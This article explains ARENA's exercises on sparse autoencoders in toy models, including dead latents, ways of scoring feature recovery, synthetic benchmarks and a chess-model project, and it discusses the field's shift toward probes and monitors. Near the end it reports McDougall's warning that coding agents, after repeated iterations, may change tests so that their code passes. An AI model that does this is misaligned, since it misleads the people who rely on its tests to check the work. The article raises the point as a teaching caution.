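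*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that all the major public recipes known to its authors include the auxiliary loss or an equivalent. At three layers of the language model Qwen3-8B, between 61% and 83% of the latents in standard SAEs died without this loss, and almost none died when it was added. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), it reduced the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 in an SAE with 9,216 latents.

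*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) still uses a version of resampling, which draws inputs uniformly and points each dead latent along the reconstruction error on its input rather than along the input itself. If an input contains one feature the SAE has learned and one it hasn't, the error points more closely towards the unlearned feature than the input does.

### Checking the answer

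A low reconstruction error doesn't show that an SAE has found the features. For example, four latents that point right, left, up and down can reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, because any number u equals ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u). No more than two are active at once, but at most one can point along one of the pentagon's feature directions.

Only the L1 penalty disfavors this solution, and only slightly. When each of the five features is active alone at the value 1, the four latents' activations sum to 1.26 on average, compared with 1 for latents along the true arrows. If λ is very small, this difference hardly affects the loss.

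A better check compares each decoder direction with the columns of W by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same. *Minor sparse coding update*, by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, finds the highest similarity between each true feature and any latent, then averages these values over the features.

In two dimensions, only a similarity very close to 1 shows that a latent has found a feature. A direction chosen at random has an average similarity of 0.94 with the nearest arrow, and even the worst possible direction, halfway between two arrows, has a similarity of 0.81 with both.

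The averaged score also doesn't penalise several latents for pointing at the same feature. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) deals with this by matching latents to features one to one and counting how many different features the latents track.

A third check is to run the SAE on fresh data. Each latent should fire on the inputs where its feature is active, and about as often. A count of dead latents, which never fire, can miss latents that fire very rarely. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents that fired on roughly one token in ten million, and almost none of them were interpretable.

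Even an SAE with perfect directions will make some mistakes on this check. When two non-adjacent features of the pentagon are both active at 1, the hidden vector is the same as the one the feature between them produces at a lower activation, so the SAE fails on such pairs, as the toy model does.

### When the SAE finds combinations

The exercise follows an experiment that Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge did at the AI company Conjecture, soon after Anthropic published the toy model. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they built artificial activations from known features and recovered the features with a one-layer autoencoder and an L1 penalty. They had not expected such a simple method to work, and it did less well on real language models. Other researchers replicated the toy part and released their code because the original code was proprietary.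 Trenton Bricken at Anthropic also replicated the toy part.

The pentagon is a favourable case because its features are independent and usually appear alone. A later group, guided by ARENA's material, tried a harder case with four features, such as two colours and two shapes, where exactly one colour and one shape are active on every input. A bottleneck model with two hidden dimensions stored the colours as an antipodal pair and the shapes as another, at right angles to the first.

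The SAEs mostly learned the diagonals, with one latent for each combination of colour and shape. When the two active features always had equal values, only one of five SAEs found any of the original features. When the values were independent, the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly.

The L1 penalty explains both results. If a colour and a shape are both active at 1, separate latents need a total activation of 2, while one latent along the diagonal needs √2, or 1.41. If their values x and y are instead independent and between 0 and 1, separate latents need x + y, which averages 1, while diagonal latents need √2 times the larger value, which averages 0.94.

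One reader objected that this was not a failure, because the SAE is trained only on hidden activations, and a different set of features could have produced the same activations. This is right for the equal-value data, where every point lies on a diagonal and no colour or shape ever appears alone, so the combinations are the better description. The experimenters accepted a similar criticism of that dataset.

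The objection is weaker for independent values. The points then fill a square whose sides are parallel to the original feature directions, and a method that looks for statistically independent components could recover those directions, although the L1 penalty doesn't favour them.

The group also tried data in which 75% of inputs contained only one feature. The SAEs found the original features more often, but still not reliably. With four latents and perfect reconstruction, the original directions need less total activation on average than the diagonals once about 22% of inputs contain a single feature. At 75%, the average is 0.63 for the original directions and 0.77 for the diagonals. This suggests that, besides any flaw in the loss function, some of the SAEs were stuck in poor solutions.

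Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, describe a case where the ideal SAE does not have the lowest loss. Their data come from two round clouds of points, so the ideal SAE would have two latents, one for each cloud. But an SAE with many suitably chosen random latents reaches a lower loss, regardless of the L1 penalty's weight or the amount of data.

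They also found that when one set of features has larger activations than another, SAEs tend to find the first set and miss the second. The exercises avoid this problem by making all features equally important.

### Thousands of known features

The pentagon has 2.5 features per dimension. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) argue that such low ratios make recovery too easy. They used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct number of active ones. The four designs they tested control how many latents fire instead of using an L1 penalty. TopK, for example, keeps a fixed number of the most active latents on each input and sets the rest to zero.

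When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the data. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of 3,200 features, counting a feature as found if its cosine similarity was above 0.8.

When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The exercise can't show this failure if its five features are equally common.

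Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a more realistic test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features occur together, and some can appear only when a more general one is present, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog". They used F1 to score how well latents detect their features. F1 combines missed detections and false alarms, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best SAEs reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the correct labels reached 0.97, so the information was present in the activations.

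Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but were among the worst at finding features. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features more tightly, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAEs and their training are at fault, since the features in their data really are directions. Their SAEs had only 4,096 latents, though, which makes it easier for a latent to mix several features. They chose so few because they expect an SAE on a language model always to have fewer latents than the model has features. Their experiment therefore tests a different situation from an exercise with enough latents for every feature.

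Part of the trouble may come from the encoder, which computes each latent from a single projection of the activations. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) consider noisy data made from on-or-off features. They prove that if one feature's direction partly overlaps with another's, no encoder of this kind can always give the correct probability that the feature is active.

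Their alternative replaces the encoder with repeated adjustments to the latents for each input. Once one latent accounts for part of the activation, the values of overlapping latents decrease. On synthetic data, this method recovered features better than standard SAEs, and its advantage grew with the amount of superposition.

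## What the exercises do for people learning SAE research

McDougall wrote the exercises by first doing the work himself and noticing what he needed to know. He starts from working code, in this case Anthropic's notebook, and replicates the main results in his own notebook. When something confuses him, he works it out and writes himself an explanation between the blocks of code. He then turns the notebook into exercises. He did most of the replication for this set in one intense weekend.

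He divides the material by asking which ideas he had to understand to write each piece of code, and tries to make each exercise test only one of them. Places where he got stuck tend to become hints. He wants each section to end with something satisfying, such as a plot, not just a passed test.

Feature dimensionality is the fraction of a hidden dimension that a feature occupies. In Anthropic's notebook, the calculation was inside a plotting function, so someone could run the code and see the plot without learning the formula. McDougall thought the concept was worth understanding and implementing, so he took the calculation out and made writing it a separate exercise.

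Most of the work in replicating the sparse autoencoder part was implementing techniques such as resampling on the toy model. McDougall also built a framework for animating the training, which helped him check whether resampling was working. In two dimensions, each latent can be drawn as an arrow. A dead latent's arrow stops moving, and after a successful resampling it jumps and then settles along a feature that no other latent represents. The published animation shows resampled latents in red.

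When choosing topics for exercises, he looks for active areas of research that teach both theory and coding and don't need much computing power. He decided against causal tracing, an influential earlier method for finding which parts of a model matter for an answer, partly because it was no longer a very active area.

### Who the set is for and how people reach it

McDougall wrote the set for ARENA participants. After talking to Neel Nanda and others in the interpretability streams of MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers, he decided to publish it for people outside the course too. O'Rourke and McDougall report that, before the SAE exercises existed, 6 of the 15 people in one of Nanda's MATS cohorts ranked ARENA's other material among their three most helpful resources.

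Few people get to do the exercises in London. ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth run, in May and June 2026, and 26 people finished the course. Everyone else can work through the notebooks online at their own pace and compare their answers with published solutions. ARENA also runs a Slack group with a channel where independent learners can form study groups, online or in person.

Other programmes teach from the same curriculum. TARA (2026) offers a 14-week course in cities across Asia and the Pacific, with classes on Saturdays so people can keep their jobs. The Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker lists CAMBRIA, a three-week bootcamp in New York in July 2026 that focuses on interpretability and reinforcement learning. Neither description mentions superposition, so it is unclear how many students in these programmes do these exercises.

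BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free online course of about 30 hours. It includes mechanistic interpretability, but students mostly read, write and discuss. BlueDot lists ARENA among the competitive programmes its graduates go on to, so the course may lead people to the exercises later.

### From the toy model to language models

McDougall recommends set 1.3.2 to most people. It keeps only the first toy-model part and the part on SAEs in toy models from the theoretical set. He says people who want to get straight to language models can probably skip the toy model altogether.

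The longest part of 1.3.2 is about using SAEs that other researchers have trained. Students load them with SAELens, a software library, and look up latents on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing them. They then rebuild the components of a latent's dashboard, a page that includes the passages of text on which the latent is most active. They also practise finding the latents involved in a particular task, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

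Another part covers circuits, the ways latents in different layers affect each other. Students calculate gradients between latents and work with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. In the part on training, they learn to interpret evaluation metrics and study SAEs on several models, including a one-layer model trained on children's stories, Gemma 2B, and a model that plays Othello.

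On these models, students must judge an SAE by its metrics and what its latents respond to, so someone who skips the toy exercises never compares an SAE's latents with the true features.

### What the surveys and careers show

ARENA surveys its participants at the start and end of each run. It reports that participants in the seventh run, which began in January 2026, rated their skill in mechanistic interpretability at 3.7 out of 10 on average at the start and 7.0 at the end. The next cohort also started at 3.7 and finished at 6.3. Their confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9.

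ARENA's fourth run, in autumn 2024, was the first with more than a handful of participants after McDougall had written the SAE exercises. It had 33 participants, up from 11 in the previous run. ARENA asked them how long they would have needed to learn the material in the one-week interpretability section on their own, and has asked later cohorts similar questions.

| Run | Participants | Applications | Estimated time to learn the interpretability week alone |
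|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, autumn 2024 | 33 | about 350 | 3.7 weeks |
| 6.0, autumn 2025 | 27 | about 280 | 3.5 weeks |
| 7.0, early 2026 | 29 | about 370 | 3.2 weeks |
| 8.0, summer 2026 | 26 | 571 | 2.4 weeks |

ARENA gives no reason for the drop in the last row. Language models may have made it easier to study alone. Some participants also got only about halfway through the week's material, so they may have had less to base an estimate on.

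These figures are only weak evidence about the superposition exercises, because the week also covers building a transformer, induction heads, probes and several other topics, and none of the published questions is about SAEs. Participants who got halfway may not have reached the superposition exercises. One former participant recalls seeing only two of five notebooks during ARENA, but later skimmed the start of the others and was able to help teach the interpretability material. That person thinks skimming gave much of the value of doing the exercises.

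The ratings are also self-assessments, with no comparison group. When ARENA asked the seventh cohort how well they had judged their initial skills, about equal numbers said they had overestimated, underestimated or accurately assessed them.

Career outcomes are also hard to attribute to the course, because ARENA selects people who are likely to work in AI safety anyway. Six members of the eighth cohort had full-time AI safety jobs lined up when the course ended, but ARENA notes that all six had their offers before it began. Another six were in hiring processes, and two of those processes came about directly through the course, which is better evidence of an effect than the six confirmed jobs.

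The *ARENA 9.0 call for applicants* says that alumni have joined research programmes such as MATS and LASR, worked as engineers at Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, and founded their own organisations, but it doesn't give numbers. TARA reports that 9 of the 15 graduates it tracked from 2025 had a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year.

### A project on chess

Participants' own research shows more directly what they can do with SAEs. ARENA ends with a week of capstone projects, and its report on the 2024 cohort links to one about a chess-playing language model, *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*. Kutasov and Steinberg spent five days on the project, using SAEs that other researchers had trained.

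The model reads games in standard chess notation and predicts the next character. The earlier researchers had found 30 latents that, by their measures, perfectly detected whether the player to move was in check. Kutasov and Steinberg looked at when these latents fired and what they did. Some were more specific than "check"; one, for example, responded to checks by a knight. When they artificially activated all 30 latents, the model became much more likely to move the king, so the latents influence its choice of move.

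They then removed the plus sign that marks a check in chess notation. The sign is redundant because the board position already shows whether the king is in check. Without it, the 30 latents almost never fired. The model's probability of making a legal move fell from about 100% to 60%, which was still higher than they expected from a model that had failed to detect the check entirely.

Latents that seemed to represent check therefore depended heavily on a punctuation mark, and the model kept some information about the check that these latents did not capture. The classification scores alone would not have revealed either fact. Kutasov and Steinberg warn that their work, done in five days, may contain bugs, but they did what the exercises are meant to teach by comparing latents with a known truth and then intervening to see what the latents do.

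The group that tested SAEs on colours and shapes had also used ARENA's material and worked directly on the toy model. These two projects show that people can go on from the exercises to small pieces of research, but not how often they do.

### Whether the skill is still wanted

In late 2023, shortly after Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, SAEs easily met McDougall's condition of being an active area. In 2025 he co-wrote a post with Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind that made the choice less obvious. They tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' prompts when the prompts differ from the training data. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples to detect one property in a model's activations. Because of this and parallel work, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, at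 least for now.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion on a wider range of tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Simple methods without SAEs gave similar results to SAEs in finding spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, two uses where SAEs had at first looked promising. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies, so the second result is not fully independent of the first.

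One defence of SAEs is that they can find properties nobody thought to label, whereas a probe needs labelled examples. This is a fair reply to the harmful-intent result, where the researchers knew what they were looking for. It is a weaker reply to Kantamneni and colleagues, because spotting an unexpected correlation is the kind of discovery people want SAEs for. Kantamneni and colleagues do say that SAEs may still be useful for other tasks.

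Since then, both of the best-known interpretability teams have changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the DeepMind team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, with measurable tasks to test progress. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced that Anthropic's team was also shifting, from trying to fully explain neural networks to safety work that can be useful within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better than fully explaining its mechanisms, which has proved difficult. Anthropic already uses such translation tools in monitors, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

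SAE research continued after DeepMind's change of direction. In its June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, six months before Lindsey's announcement, Anthropic published work on SAEs that average over a turn of conversation. The work describes SAEs as a valuable tool. It is too early to tell how much of this work will continue under Anthropic's new priorities. Much of the work on dead latents and synthetic benchmarks also dates from 2026. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, an undated survey entry, estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people work full-time in the area. It lists a critique with the fairly accurate title "The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising".

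ARENA's curriculum has moved in the same direction. In its call for the seventh run, ARENA (2025) listed superposition among the main interpretability topics. The *ARENA 9.0 call for applicants* lists linear probes and "pragmatic interpretability" instead, and offers superposition only as an option. One participant in the eighth run asked whether the course should spend less time on mechanistic interpretability, given the industry's changing priorities. Interpretability was still that cohort's most popular week, chosen by 9 of 26, down from 15 of 29 in the run before.

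In early 2026, McDougall added exercises on three other ways of studying a model's activations. Students train linear probes, including probes for deception. They use activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. They also build attribution graphs, which trace how latents in one layer contribute to later latents and to the output.

Probes and oracles don't require an SAE, so a student can learn them without these exercises. Attribution graphs use latents, and ARENA teaches them together with transcoders and SAE circuits. Students doing that work still benefit from knowing how a latent can die or merge two features into one.

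### Exercises by hand or with a language model

In earlier versions of the course, ARENA told students to write their answers without an AI coding assistant, because details such as the exact matrix multiplications in attention matter for understanding how a model works. McDougall thinks this is still partly true, but in 2026 he leans towards having more people use language models to go through the material faster. He suggests that they complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile.

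He also explains why someone with a coding agent and the original paper might still want the course. Its notebooks run without broken libraries, its exercises come in a sensible order, and its explanations connect each method to the rest of the field. Some of the newer exercises show students how a method can fail. In one, they have to work out why an attempt to steer a model failed. McDougall thinks agents are very good at producing a decent first version, but warns that with further iterations they may change the tests so that their code passes.

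He doesn't say which superposition exercises to do by hand, but his reasoning suggests those where the code implements the concept being taught, such as the bottleneck model and its loss, feature dimensionality, and resampling. Students miss little if a language model writes the plotting code. It can write the resampling code too, but the student needs to know what a revived latent should do next, because an SAE with a faulty resampling step may still reach a low reconstruction error.
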